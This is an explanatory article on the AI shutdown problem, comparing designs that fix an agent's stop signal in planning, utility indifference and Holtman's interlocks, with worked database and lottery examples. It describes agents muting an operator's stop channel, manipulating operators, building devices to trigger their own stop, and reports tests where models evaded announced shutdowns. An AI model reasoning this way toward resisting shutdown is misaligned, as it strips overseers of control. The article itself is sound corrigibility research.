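# Fixing an Agent's Stop Signal in Planning: Never Pressed, Always Pressed or a Set Probability

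## The agent, the stop signal and the example used throughout

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The people who run one usually keep some way to halt it, such as a button, a command or a message from an authorised operator. In AI safety research, the shutdown problem is the problem of designing an agent that halts when ordered to, does not interfere with the decision to give the order, and does useful work in the meantime. Much of the difficulty comes from the second requirement, because an agent that can predict the consequences of its actions may realise that a stop would set back its goal and that it can make a stop less likely.

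Some designs try to remove the agent's gain from interfering with its stop signal by changing what it assumes while it plans. The designer fixes the signal in the agent's planning as never pressed, always pressed, or pressed with a set probability that the agent's actions can't change. The agent still obeys a real order to stop. The designer must choose the value and decide whether the agent treats it as a fact it has learned or as a setting imposed from outside. These decisions affect the agent's behavior long before anyone tries to stop it, including how much risk it takes and how much care it puts into being easy to stop.

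### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the version of the problem that most later work starts from. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they study a shutdown button as a small, tractable case. Their agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a last action. It maximises the average value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each course of events. The researchers look for a utility function that makes the agent shut down after a press, gives it no reason to prevent or cause a press, ensures that any helper programs it builds also obey shutdown, and otherwise has it do its ordinary task. None of the functions they tried met all these requirements.

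Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states the demand more briefly: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Newer statements don't refer to a button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, refers to shutdown requests and limits the demand to specified circumstances. He also drops the ban on causing a request, since an agent about to do great damage perhaps ought to invite one. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, required the order to come from an authorised operator and gave agents a tool for checking the sender's signature. They inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of software work and ran 63,000 such tests on seven recent models. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on three sets of tasks, sometimes after the signature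 had been verified. These tests measure obedience to a request that has already arrived, not whether an agent would act earlier to keep it from arriving, which is the problem that fixing the signal addresses.

### The parts of the model

The stop signal B is the variable in the agent's world model that represents whether a human has ordered it to stop. B=1 means pressed and B=0 means not pressed. The agent should maximise the normal utility, U_N, while nobody has stopped it, and the shutdown utility, U_S, afterwards. U_S might, for instance, reward an orderly halt. The real probability of a press is p.

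The agent also has a planning model, which is the model of the world it uses to score its plans. Designers may deliberately make this model differ from what the agent predicts will happen. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes the separation explicit by drawing two diagrams for each agent, one of the world in which it acts and learns, and one of the world it constructs internally to compare actions. In an ordinary design, the second is the best available projection of the first, and Holtman calls such an agent a factual planning agent. It plans with its real forecast of the stop signal, including how its own actions affect the signal.

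U_N and U_S need a common scale because an agent that is unsure whether it will be stopped has to weigh one against the other. Adding 1,000 to every value of U_S would not change the agent's behaviour after a press, since it would still rank the ways of halting in the same order. But it could greatly change the agent's behaviour before a press, as Soares and colleagues point out.

### Three plans and their payoffs

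Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database, and the operator may stop the job partway through. The agent can choose from three plans. Commit takes the old database apart along the way, which gives the best result if the agent finishes but leaves a broken database if it doesn't. Checkpoint is slower because it keeps a working copy at every stage. Quick moves only the most important records and finishes before a stop could make any difference. The last two columns of the table give each plan's expected value when p is 0.3, first if the agent leaves the signal alone and then if it interferes.

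| Plan | Payoff if not stopped (U_N) | Payoff if stopped (U_S) | Real value at p = 0.3 | Value after paying 5 to cut p to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 100 | −60 | 52 | 93.4 |
| Checkpoint | 80 | 20 | 62 | 74.4 |
| Quick | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 |

Commit's real expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−60) = 52, and the same calculation gives 62 for Checkpoint. An agent that took the 30% chance of a stop as given would therefore choose Checkpoint.

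A factual planner treats the probability of a stop as something it can change. Suppose the agent can mute the channel through which the operator sends the order, which cuts the probability of a stop to 0.01 but lowers utility by 5 units whether or not a stop comes. Commit then has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−60) − 5 = 93.4, compared with 62 for Checkpoint without interference. The planner therefore mutes the channel and abandons the working copies, which were worthwhile only while a stop was a serious possibility. It would do this as long as muting lowered utility by less than 36.4 units.

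For a given plan, the gain from blocking is the fall in p times the gap between the two payoffs, minus the 5 lost by blocking. Commit has a gap of 160, so blocking gains 0.29 × 160 − 5 = 41.4. Quick has no gap, so blocking loses 5. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that if the payoff for shutting down is low enough, the agent will accept a loss on its ordinary task to make a press less likely. For Commit, that payoff is low enough if it is under about 82.8.

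If the payoff for shutting down is too high, the agent has a reason to get itself stopped. Suppose Quick had a value of 120 after a stop, and the agent could guarantee a stop by giving up 5. Its best move would be to get itself stopped, for a value of 115. Soares and colleagues observe that an agent with no access to its own button might deliberately do something harmful to make its programmers press it. Thornley derives similar results without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. Given several conditions on its preferences, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably choose an available action that lowers the chance of a press, and one that prefers it pressed will reliably choose an available action that raises it.

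Both kinds of interference depend on the agent's influence over the signal. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event riggable if its probability depends on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). The factual planner has a reason to interfere because B is riggable and the planner's payoffs differ between B=0 and B=1. If either condition failed, it would have no reason to interfere.

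### Doubts about how general the incentive is

The payoffs above are based on the questionable assumption that an uninterrupted Commit is worth 100 whatever the operator's reasons for wanting to stop it. Thorstad argues that real agents may not be like this. A request to stop is evidence about the value of finishing. The operator may have noticed that the new database is corrupting the records, and an agent that cares about the records should then value finishing less. If a request would lead the agent to revise the value of finishing from 100 to −100, each stop it blocked would leave it 40 worse off than stopping at −60.

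Thorstad also questions a condition in Thornley's proof that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button or leaves it alone, not about which it did. An agent that gives weight to human wishes might well care whether it tampered once someone has asked it to stop. The older, less formal argument that staying in operation helps with almost any goal has a related problem, because an agent can have several goals, and what helps with one may not help with the whole set.

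Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the incentive exists, but only for an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in human override, either as evidence about the goal or as a remedy for its own mistakes. For such an agent, the possibility of being overridden lowers how fully it can expect to achieve nearly any goal. Clark concedes that this establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, so the argument cannot be used to predict what a given agent will do. If an agent is uncertain of its objective, the incentive can reverse, and the agent may prefer to defer.

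Experiments have not established how closely current systems resemble the settled agent. Thorstad discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models, working on mathematics problems, got around an announced shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to comply, the rate fell to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, models explained between 12% and 26% of their non-compliant responses by saying that the task came first. That sounds like the factual planner's reasoning, but Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason does not establish a model's motivation. The database agent is best taken as a clear case of the incentive, with no claim about how common such agents are.

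### Fixing the signal in the planning model

One way to remove the incentive is to change the payoffs. The method called utility indifference corrects the agent's utility so that being stopped is worth as much to it as not being stopped. Armstrong (2010) introduced it in *Utility indifference* with the story of an AI whose overseer keeps a finger on a detonator. Another way is to fix the signal, which removes the agent's influence over it in the planning model. The designer sets q, the probability of a press in that model, and q stays the same whatever the agent plans to do. A q of 0 means never pressed, and a q of 1 means always pressed.

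There are two ways for an agent to plan with a fixed value of B.

**Conditioning**, the evidential reading, treats the signal's value as something the agent has learned. The agent updates its beliefs about what caused the signal, just as it would if it had actually observed that value.

**Intervening**, the causal reading, means setting the value directly in the model and cutting the links from its causes, so beliefs about those causes don't change.

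If the operator tends to stop the job when a disk is failing, conditioning on B=0 makes the agent more confident that the disk is sound, but intervening to set B=0 does not change its belief about the disk. The usual notation for an intervention is the do-operator, which Carey and Everitt (2023) define in *Human Control* for models in which a function computes each variable from its causes and random inputs. In such a model, do(B=0) replaces the function for B with the constant 0 and leaves the other functions unchanged.

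With an intervention, the agent gives each plan the score

J_q = (1 − q) E[U_N | do(B=0)] + q E[U_S | do(B=1)]

where E stands for the expected value if the agent follows that plan. The conditional counterpart has the same weights and drops the do-operator:

(1 − q) E[U_N | B=0] + q E[U_S | B=1]

A factual planner in effect uses the conditional formula with the real p in place of q. Its p depends on the plan, so it can raise its score by shifting probability towards the case that scores higher. A planner with a constant q can't do this, because its plan doesn't change q. Carey and Everitt describe a causal design under the name causal indifference, which they credit to 2016 work by Taylor, and note that it gives the agent no incentive to influence the instruction.

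In the database example, a plan's payoff depends only on the plan and on B, so both formulas give the same scores. Commit scores 100(1 − q) − 60q, or 100 − 160q, Checkpoint scores 80 − 60q, and Quick scores 50. Muting the channel lowers each payoff by 5, so the scores become 95 − 160q, 75 − 60q and 45. The agent therefore gains nothing by muting at any q, though the ranking of the three plans changes with q. The two formulas give different scores once the signal also gives information about something else that affects the payoffs, as it would with the failing disk.

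Fixing the signal removes only the agent's direct reason to block it. If muting the channel also saved the agent 8 units of work, the agent would gain a net 3 units at every q, so it would mute the channel. In Holtman's more alarming example, an agent rewarded for making paperclips might consider threatening people into helping it, and might calculate that threats work better once it has cut off access to the stop button. In the agent's planning model, the button has no effect on the agent, but people still react to whether they can reach it.

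### Obeying the real signal

The value of q affects how the agent scores its plans but doesn't determine what it does when ordered to stop. An agent with q=0 can still forecast a 30% chance of a stop for every purpose other than scoring plans, and it needs something else to make it halt.

Holtman uses a hard rule under which pressing the button switches the agent's operating mode from "go" to "stop". In "go" mode the agent takes whatever action came out best in planning. In "stop" mode it ignores the plan and does nothing at every later step. The planning model leaves this rule out, so in the model the agent keeps working even after someone presses the button. This arrangement needs no shutdown utility. Doing nothing can be a poor way to stop if half the records are in transit, and Holtman allows for a prepared shutdown routine instead.

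Soares and colleagues give the agent an objective that switches when it observes a press. If it observes no press, it maximises U_N. After a press, it maximises U_S plus a correction. The correction depends only on what the agent did before the press, so it cannot affect the choice of a last action, and they prove that the agent then acts exactly as a maximiser of U_S would. Such an agent can wind its work down carefully if U_S is well written, but they regard writing a good U_S as a hard problem. For example, U_S would have to determine whether an agent in the middle of putting up a building should drop the controls of its heavy machinery at once or take down what it has built.

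Neither arrangement repairs a bad plan after the agent has chosen it. If the database agent plans with q=0, chooses Commit and receives the order halfway through, it stops, and the company gets the −60. Commit scores 100 in the agent's planning model, but its real value at p = 0.3 is 52.

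## Conditioning on the signal or intervening on it

Conditioning and intervening give different scores when something affects both the payoff and the operator's decision, as a failing disk would. Suppose the new disk has a 25% chance of being faulty. The operator has diagnostic tools and stops the job with probability 0.9 if the disk is faulty and 0.1 if it isn't. The overall probability of a press is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same p as before.

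Before an order to stop could arrive, the agent can erase an old backup to free space. Erasing it gains 20 if the new disk is sound and loses 100 if it is faulty, whether or not the operator later stops the job. Keeping the backup scores 0. The real expected value of erasing it is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × (−100) = −10, so the agent should keep it.

An agent that intervenes to set B=0 reaches the same conclusion. The intervention cuts the signal's link to the disk, so the chance of a fault stays at 25% and erasing the backup scores −10. Intervening to set B=1 also leaves the chance at 25%, so the score is −10 for every q.

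An agent that conditions on B=0 reasons as if the operator could have stopped the job but let it run. A faulty disk and no press occur together with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and no press occurs with probability 0.7. The agent's belief in a fault therefore falls to 0.025/0.7, or about 3.6%. Erasing the backup now scores 15.7, so the agent erases it. If the agent conditions on B=1 instead, its belief in a fault rises to 0.225/0.3 = 75% and the score falls to −70.

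| Assumption in the planning model | Chance of the hazard | Score for erasing the backup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene: B=0 or B=1 | 25% | −10 | Keep |
| Condition on B=0 (not pressed) | 3.6% | 15.7 | Erase |
| Condition on B=1 (pressed) | 75% | −70 | Keep |

The 3.6% would be correct if the agent had waited and seen that no order came. But it hasn't waited, so it is relying on an inspection result it doesn't have. By the time the operator finds the fault and presses, the backup is gone.

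Weighting the two conditional scores by the real probabilities gives the right answer again: 0.7 × 15.7 + 0.3 × (−70) = −10. This works because the agent's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it might come to hold, weighted by how likely it is to hold each. With any other weight, the average differs from the current belief. If the −70 score has weight q, the conditional score for erasing the backup is 15.7 − 85.7q, so the agent erases it whenever q is below about 0.18. A designer who chose q = 0.1 for reasons unrelated to disks would in effect lower the agent's estimate of a fault from 25% to about 11%.

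Intervening can also lead to a mistake. Suppose the agent would erase the backup only at the end of the job, so that a stop would prevent it. The operator's check now catches nine faulty disks in ten before the backup is gone. The real value of planning to erase is 0.675 × 20 + 0.025 × (−100) = 11, where 0.675 is the chance of a sound disk and no stop, and 0.025 is the chance of a faulty disk and no stop. An agent that conditions on B=0 correctly favours erasing in this case. An agent that intervenes scores the plan at −10(1 − q), so it keeps the backup and gives up the 11. Intervening cuts the link between the disk and the signal, which leaves the protection from the operator's judgement out of the agent's calculation. The same cut makes the agent misjudge the value of bets on what humans intend to do.

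### The correction used in utility indifference

Utility indifference changes only the agent's payoffs, yet it produces an agent that plans as if the signal were fixed. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, the agent's utility after taking action a is

U = U_N if B=0

U = U_S + f(a) if B=1

with the correction

f(a) = E[U_N | B=0; a] − E[U_S | B=1; a]

where "; a" means that the agent takes action a. The term that f adds pays the agent what it would have expected if nobody had stopped it. The term that f subtracts takes away what it expects to get from a stop.

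Write p_a for the real probability of a press after action a. The expected value of the corrected utility is

E[U; a] = (1 − p_a) E[U_N | B=0; a] + p_a (E[U_S | B=1; a] + f(a))

Putting in the definition of f cancels E[U_S | B=1; a] and leaves

E[U; a] = (1 − p_a) E[U_N | B=0; a] + p_a E[U_N | B=0; a] = E[U_N | B=0; a]

The probability p_a has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by raising or lowering it. The remaining expression is the conditional formula with q = 0. The agent is therefore a never-pressed agent in the evidential reading, even though its designer never told it to disregard a stop and its forecast of one may be perfectly accurate. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the agent observes the signal, it acts exactly like a maximiser of U_N that believes no press will occur.

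In the database example, the correction is 160 for Commit, 60 for Checkpoint and 0 for Quick. If the operator stops Commit partway, the agent gets −60 + 160 = 100, the same as for finishing. It therefore chooses Commit and leaves the channel alone. The correction for erasing the early backup is 15.7 − (−70) = 85.7. This makes a stop worth as much to the agent as an uninterrupted job, even though a stop usually means a faulty disk and a lost backup.

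Carey and Everitt compare this method with causal indifference, which scores a plan by E[U_N | do(B=0)] + E[U_S | do(B=1)] in the notation used here. That score is twice J_q at q = 1/2, so the two rank plans the same way. The two methods differ both in the value of q and in whether the agent conditions or intervenes, and either could cause a difference in behaviour. Carey and Everitt find that the causally indifferent agent prepares for a stop order and the utility-indifferent agent doesn't. The causally indifferent agent prepares because its score gives weight to U_S. An agent that intervened with q = 0 would give U_S no weight, so it would have no more reason to prepare than the utility-indifferent agent.

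The do-operator gives causal indifference a narrower advantage. A conditional expectation is undefined if its condition has probability zero, so if an action made a press certain, E[U_N | B=0; a] and the correction would both be undefined. To prove that utility indifference gives an obedient agent, Carey and Everitt need to assume that both values of the signal stay possible under every policy. They drop this assumption for causal indifference, since an intervention is defined even if the value it sets had probability zero. They also prove a stronger form of obedience for causal indifference, which covers an order imposed by intervention as well as the orders that would actually arise under the agent's policy. Both proofs also assume that an agent with no stake in the signal will leave the human able to tell when a stop is needed.

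### Managing the news

Improbable conditions cause more trouble than impossible ones, because the agent can choose actions that exploit them. Soares and colleagues give an example in which a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build an arm that presses its own stop button if the coin lands tails. Watching is worth 5, since an unpressed button gives no information about the coin. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads, so building the arm scores 10 and the agent builds it.

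This is managing the news, because the arm only makes "not pressed" better news than it was. It doesn't affect the coin, and it raises the chance of a press to at least one half. The agent still plans as if the button were certain not to be pressed. It doesn't mind the stops because of the correction f. When the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, f gives the agent what it expected to get in the unpressed case, which is now 10.

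An agent that intervenes to set B=0 gains nothing by building the arm. In its planning model, the coin can land tails and the arm can move, but the signal stays at "not pressed" and the agent continues with a result worth nothing. The coin is still fair, so both actions score 5, and with any penalty for building the arm, the agent would choose not to build it.

Conversely, if a device already presses the button when the coin lands heads, the conditioning agent wants to remove it, because with the device in place an unpressed button means tails. Similarly, an agent that expects its operators to stop it whenever it gets what it wants has a reason to change the operators. Soares and colleagues add that an agent with no access to its button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it doesn't get what it wants, so that its operators press the button. They compare this behaviour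 to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be, and which the philosopher David Lewis criticised in 1981 as "an irrational policy of managing the news." They suggest replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning as a possible repair, but do not work it out.

### Fallenstein's lottery

Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, extended the objection with a lottery example. Suppose U_N is 100 in ordinary circumstances and 10,000 if the agent wins a lottery with odds of one in a million. The agent buys a ticket and builds a device that presses the stop button unless the ticket wins. If the button is not pressed, the ticket must have won, so conditioning on B=0 gives the plan a score of 10,000.

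Without the device, buying the ticket scores

0.999999 × 100 + 0.000001 × 10,000 = 100.01

to two decimal places. The conditioning agent would give up almost 9,900 units to have the device in place. In reality, the device has no effect on the draw, and the agent will be stopped in 999,999 cases out of a million. An agent that intervenes gives the plan a score of 100.01 with or without the device, since setting the signal to "not pressed" leaves the ticket's chances as they were.

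The conditional score doesn't depend on the odds of winning, so a lottery with odds of one in a billion would also score 10,000. The agent acts as if it could bring about any event of positive probability by arranging to be stopped if the event doesn't happen. Any uncertain outcome that U_N ranks highly could take the place of the winning ticket, including the success of a plan that would almost certainly fail.

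Raising q above 0 doesn't remove the problem. At q = 0.3, the unpressed case still contributes 0.7 × 10,000 = 7,000 to the score with the device in place, compared with about 70 without the device. At q = 1, the evidential agent has a matching incentive. It scores a plan by E[U_S | B=1], so it gains by arranging that a stop comes only when stopping would go smoothly. It could do this by blocking the stop order whenever it has left things in a bad state.

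The earlier calculation for the backup was correct when q equalled p, the real probability of a press, but the agent's actions can make the two differ. The device raises the real probability from 0.3 to 0.999999. If q stays at 0.3, the score still counts the win as likely. If q changes with the real probability, the score is accurate, but q then depends on the plan, so the agent is a factual planner again and has a reason to interfere with the signal. Intervening avoids this choice because it leaves the probabilities of everything upstream of the signal unchanged.

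### Imitating an intervention with rare events

Using the do-operator requires a model with a labelled variable for the stop signal and known links to its causes, which a designer may not have. In her 2016 work on causal indifference, Taylor showed how to get the same effect from an ordinary utility function and a random event. She uses a die with three faces, a, b and blank. Faces a and b each come up with a tiny probability ε, and the blank face comes up otherwise.

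If the die shows a, a hidden mechanism keeps the stop button from going down, however hard anyone pushes. If it shows b, the mechanism pushes the button down by itself. If it shows the blank face, the mechanism does nothing and the button responds to people as usual. The agent can see whether the button went down but can't see the die. Taylor gives it the utility function

U = w [die shows a] U_N + (1 − w) [die shows b] U_S

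where each bracket equals 1 if the die shows that face and 0 otherwise. The weight w is a constant between 0 and 1. The expected value of this utility is

ε (w E[U_N | do(B=0)] + (1 − w) E[U_S | do(B=1)])

The die is independent of the disk, the coin, the lottery and the operator's state of mind, so a signal set by the die gives no information about any of them. If the die shows a, the chance of a faulty disk is still 25%, and erasing the early backup is still a bad idea. Fallenstein's device also fails, because when the die shows a and the ticket loses, the device pushes at a button that won't move, and the agent carries on with 100.

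Taylor's q is the weight on "not pressed," written here as w. In the database example, q is the probability of a press, so Taylor's q equals 1 − q in that notation. Mixing up the two conventions can change the agent's choice. The agent chooses Checkpoint when the weight on "pressed" is 0.3, as before, but chooses Quick when the weight on "not pressed" is 0.3, because Commit then scores −12, Checkpoint 38 and Quick 50. Multiplying every score by ε doesn't change the ranking, however small ε is.

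Such an agent obeys a real order because it can't see the die, even though its utility is zero whenever the die shows the blank face, which is nearly always. Once the button has been pressed, the agent can rule out face a. Its actions then matter to it only if the die shows b, so it should maximise U_S. If the button isn't pressed, the agent can rule out b and maximises U_N.

Armstrong and O'Rourke generalize this construction. The designer replaces the real event with two stand-in events whose probabilities the agent can't affect. One can happen only when the real event happens, and the other only when it doesn't. Each stand-in is paired with one of the two rewards and is independent of that reward, and the agent can never be certain that neither stand-in has occurred. They prove that once the real event is certain whatever the agent does, the agent pursues the reward paired with that event.

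Their example needs no hidden mechanism. A robot at the door of a concert gives wristbands to people it takes to be adults, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Half of the people are adults, and looks are a correct guide to age two times out of three. A human checks one person in a hundred at random, and the robot loses a point for each mistake the human finds. The robot would earn an average of about 0.5 per person by giving wristbands only to people who look adult, but it earns 0.99 by giving one to everybody, so it does that.

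Armstrong and O'Rourke then change the reward so that a drink counts only if the human checked the customer. The robot earns a point if that customer had a valid ID and loses a point if not. The robot has no influence over who has a valid ID or whom the human checks. It now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. The random checks serve the same purpose as Taylor's die, because in those rare cases something other than the robot's choice determines who gets a wristband.

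The use of a rare event comes from Armstrong's original story about the detonator. In Fallenstein's reconstruction, the order to switch travels along a wire with a tiny chance of failing, and the agent's compensation is based on what it would get if the order had been sent but had not arrived. In the lottery example, an order means that the ticket lost, so the compensation brings the agent up to only 100. This agent acts like a never-pressed agent that intervenes, whereas the formula in *Corrigibility* gives one that conditions. The protection works only if the agent can't affect the wire. If the agent could make the order certain and make the wire fail only when the ticket won, it would again score the plan at 10,000.

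### Bias, influence and Armstrong's correction

Armstrong later compared the two readings, which he called the evidential and causal counterfactuals. His evidential version gives the signal a fixed probability and has the agent act as if it can't change that probability. He objected that the agent will then try to manipulate what happens given a press or given no press, as it does in the lottery. His causal version relies on a rare event like the broken wire. He objected that this compares the wrong situations, because an operator who pressed a button that didn't work, and who may well resist, is not in the same position as one who chose not to press.

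The comparison also depends on the difference between biasing an event and influencing it. An agent biases an event if it changes the event's average probability. It can influence the event without biasing it, for example by replacing a decision that was equally likely to go either way with a fair coin toss. After a discussion of the proposal, Armstrong conceded that he had misclassified the readings. In the corrected classification, the causal counterfactual can't be biased or influenced, and the evidential counterfactual can be both.

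An agent can manage the news by influencing the button without biasing it, as the faulty disk example shows. Suppose the agent can improve the operator's diagnostics so that a faulty disk always leads to a press, while the rate of false alarms falls from 10% to about 6.7%. The probability of a press is still 0.3 (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.067). But an unpressed button would now guarantee that the disk is sound, so the conditional score for erasing the early backup would rise from 15.7 to 20. The conditioning agent would give up as much as 4.3 points of score for the improvement.

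Someone monitoring only how often the agent gets stopped would see no change, and the operator might welcome the better diagnostics. But the agent would still erase the backup before the diagnostics could help, for a real value of −10 minus whatever it paid. Holding p constant would not rule out this behaviour, because the agent could still affect which cases lead to a press.

Armstrong's conclusion about the causal version applies only to the event that sets the signal in the planning model, so it doesn't show that people are safe from the agent's influence. Carey and Everitt construct a case where both conditioning and intervening fail. A human operator is equally likely to want the system to shut down or to continue, and asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one, unless the system has manipulated them. The system gets more reward for manipulating the operator, for reasons unconnected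 with the request, so both the conditioning agent and the intervening agent do so and then obey whatever request arrives. The operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown that was needed, and the average outcome is −1/4, worse than the 0 from shutting down.

### When to compute the compensation

The correction f(a) does not depend on anything that happens after the agent's action, so it gives a stopped agent the average of the unpressed cases, even when the agent's own case turned out much worse. This is why an agent whose ticket has lost receives 10,000. A designer can still compensate the agent and avoid this problem by calculating the amount later, from what has actually happened.

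Armstrong and O'Rourke do this for an agent that switches from one reward to another at a set time. Just after the switch, the agent receives an added reward equal to the best value it could still have expected under the old reward, given its actual history, minus the value it expects under the new one. They prove that the agent acts optimally for the old reward until the switch and for the new reward afterwards. In the concert example, the added reward cancels the robot's gain from handing out extra wristbands, so the robot stops doing it.

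Applying the same rule to a press removes the incentive to manage the news. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent receives nothing, which is what tails was worth, and the arm plan's score falls back to 5. An agent whose ticket loses gets 100. For the early backup, the compensation after a press reflects the 75% chance of a faulty disk given a press. The stopped agent ends up with −70 and the unstopped agent expects 15.7, which average to −10 at the real probabilities. In all three cases the score equals the one from intervening to set B=0, although the designer has changed only when the calculation is done.

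If the compensation for shutting down is calculated late, a different gap remains. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a system that learns what a human wants. The system obeys any shutdown order it receives, but it can receive one only in certain situations, called button states. There is a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error, and in half of those cases the human would lose 50 if nobody stopped the system. The compensation is calculated once the system reaches a button state and equals the reward it expects from that point on. This makes the system indifferent to an order once it is in a button state, but doesn't affect whether it goes there.

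A small change in the system's reward for one route can determine whether the button is useful. If going around the button state slightly reduces the system's reward, the faulty system passes through that state and the human can stop it. The human can then expect 0.9, from a gain of 1 when the reward function is correct and 0 when it isn't. If the detour slightly increases the system's reward, perhaps because the system can reuse the button's hardware for something else, the faulty system takes the detour. The 5% chance of losing 50 then contributes −2.5 to the human's expected result, and no way of giving instructions brings the total above zero.

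Carey considers setting the compensation equal to what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown, so that the compensation includes any profit from the detour. The system is then exactly indifferent, so its choice is often undefined. The human could break ties, but they would arise in every button state and whenever an action could change the chance of a shutdown. A system that deferred to the human each time would have little autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

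Exact indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep the compensation scheme. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would expect no gain or loss from deleting its corrective reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would make the scheme more stable and probably leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. The agent then has a small incentive to influence the switch. If the database agent's correction subtracted only 99% of the shutdown payoff, a stopped Commit would be worth 100 − 0.6 = 99.4 to it, against 100 for an uninterrupted one. Cutting the probability of a stop from 0.3 to 0.01 would gain it 0.29 × 0.6, or about 0.17. It would not mute the channel if doing so lowered its payoff by 5, but it would if the reduction were less than 0.17.

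## Planning as if the stop will never come

An agent with q = 0 scores every plan as if nobody will stop it. In the database example, it therefore chooses Commit, which at p = 0.3 is really worth 10 less than Checkpoint.

How much value the agent loses by assuming it won't be stopped depends on p, the real probability of a stop. Commit's real value is 100 − 160p and Checkpoint's is 80 − 60p, and the two are equal at p = 0.2. Below that, Commit is the best of the three plans, so the agent loses nothing by making the assumption.

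| Real probability of a stop (p) | Real value of Commit | Best plan and its real value | Loss from planning with q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84 | Commit, 84 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 68 | Commit or Checkpoint, 68 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 52 | Checkpoint, 62 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | Checkpoint or Quick, 50 | 30 |
| 0.9 | −44 | Quick, 50 | 94 |

An agent that plans as if the stop will never come does well in three respects at work that operators seldom interrupt. It takes no precautions against a stop, doesn't rush to finish before one could come, and has no direct reason to mute the operator's channel.

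### Side bets at any odds

The threshold of 0.2 comes from the payoffs of these plans, and with other payoffs the agent can choose wrongly at a much lower p. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins 1 if the job runs to the end and loses 100 if a stop comes. At p = 0.3, the bet's real value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−100) = −29.3. The never-pressed agent values it at 1 and accepts. It would accept even if the possible loss were a million, because it assigns zero probability to a stop.

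This bet is worth taking only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%. A rarer stop doesn't protect the agent from bad bets like this, because a bet that wins 1 is bad whenever the possible loss exceeds (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.001, a possible loss of 1,000 is enough to make the bet bad.

The agent also turns down worthwhile insurance. If the probability of a stop is 0.3, a policy that costs 1 and pays 60 after a stop has an expected value of 0.3 × 60 − 1 = 17, but the agent values it at −1 because it assumes the stop will never come.

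An ordinary contract can act as a side bet. A supplier might take 1 off its price if the agent agrees to pay a penalty of 100 for leaving the job unfinished. Someone who knew how the agent plans could sell it ten such contracts, at an expected loss to the agent of 293, and would then profit from provoking a stop. Conditioning and intervening give the same result here because the payoff depends only on whether the stop comes.

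### Effective disbelief

An agent can plan as if the stop will never come even if its beliefs about the stop are accurate. In a method Armstrong and O'Rourke call effective disbelief, the designer gives the agent a constant reward c whenever some event occurs, and its ordinary reward otherwise. They illustrate this with a coin toss. An agent convinced that a coin will land tails would bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair would do the same if it received a fixed reward whenever the coin landed heads, because its bet couldn't change its reward in that case.

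With a stop as the event, the expected value of a plan is

p c + (1 − p) E[U_N | B=0]

If the agent can't affect p, the term p c is the same for every plan and 1 − p is a fixed multiplier. The agent therefore ranks its plans by E[U_N | B=0], as it would if it thought a stop impossible. Commit beats Checkpoint by 0.7 × 20 = 14 for any c.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to their concert robot by setting its reward to zero for every customer the human doesn't check. The robot then acts as if the human checked everybody and stops handing out extra wristbands.

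The method fails if the agent can change the probability of the event. Suppose c is 0 and the database agent can mute the operator's channel, which lowers Commit's payoff from 100 to 95. Muting raises Commit's expected value from 0.7 × 100 = 70 to 0.99 × 95 = 94.05, so the agent mutes it. If c were 200, the agent would try to get itself stopped. Utility indifference, the other way to get conditional never-pressed planning, avoids this by replacing the constant with a correction that varies with the plan.

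A constant reward also gives the agent no reason to halt well, or at all, once the order arrives, because it then earns c whatever it does. Something outside the reward therefore has to make it stop.

### Holtman's interlock agent

Holtman's switch between "go" and "stop" modes is a mechanism of this kind. It is part of a design for an agent with safety interlocks, which are devices that halt a machine under set conditions. At every time step, the agent learns from its past observations how the world responds to its actions, then builds a planning model that starts from the current situation but leaves out the switch. It works out the best policy in that model and, in "go" mode, takes the policy's first action in the real world.

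Three conditions permanently switch the mode to "stop": someone presses the emergency button, a time limit runs out, or the expected utility that the agent calculates in its planning model exceeds a ceiling. The time limit covers the case where the people overseeing the agent can no longer act. Holtman treats the expected utility as a measure of the agent's power, whether that power comes from intelligence or resources. A sudden jump could mean that the agent is improving faster than people can react, so the interlock stops it.

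Holtman rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent will see that the interlocks stand in the way of its reward and remove them. The objection, Holtman argues, confuses the agent in the planning model with the agent in the world. Only the agent in the model maximises the reward, and nothing in its world can halt it. The agent in the real world carries out whatever action the planning procedure selects. Greater intelligence would improve the plans, but it would not add the missing interlocks to the model.

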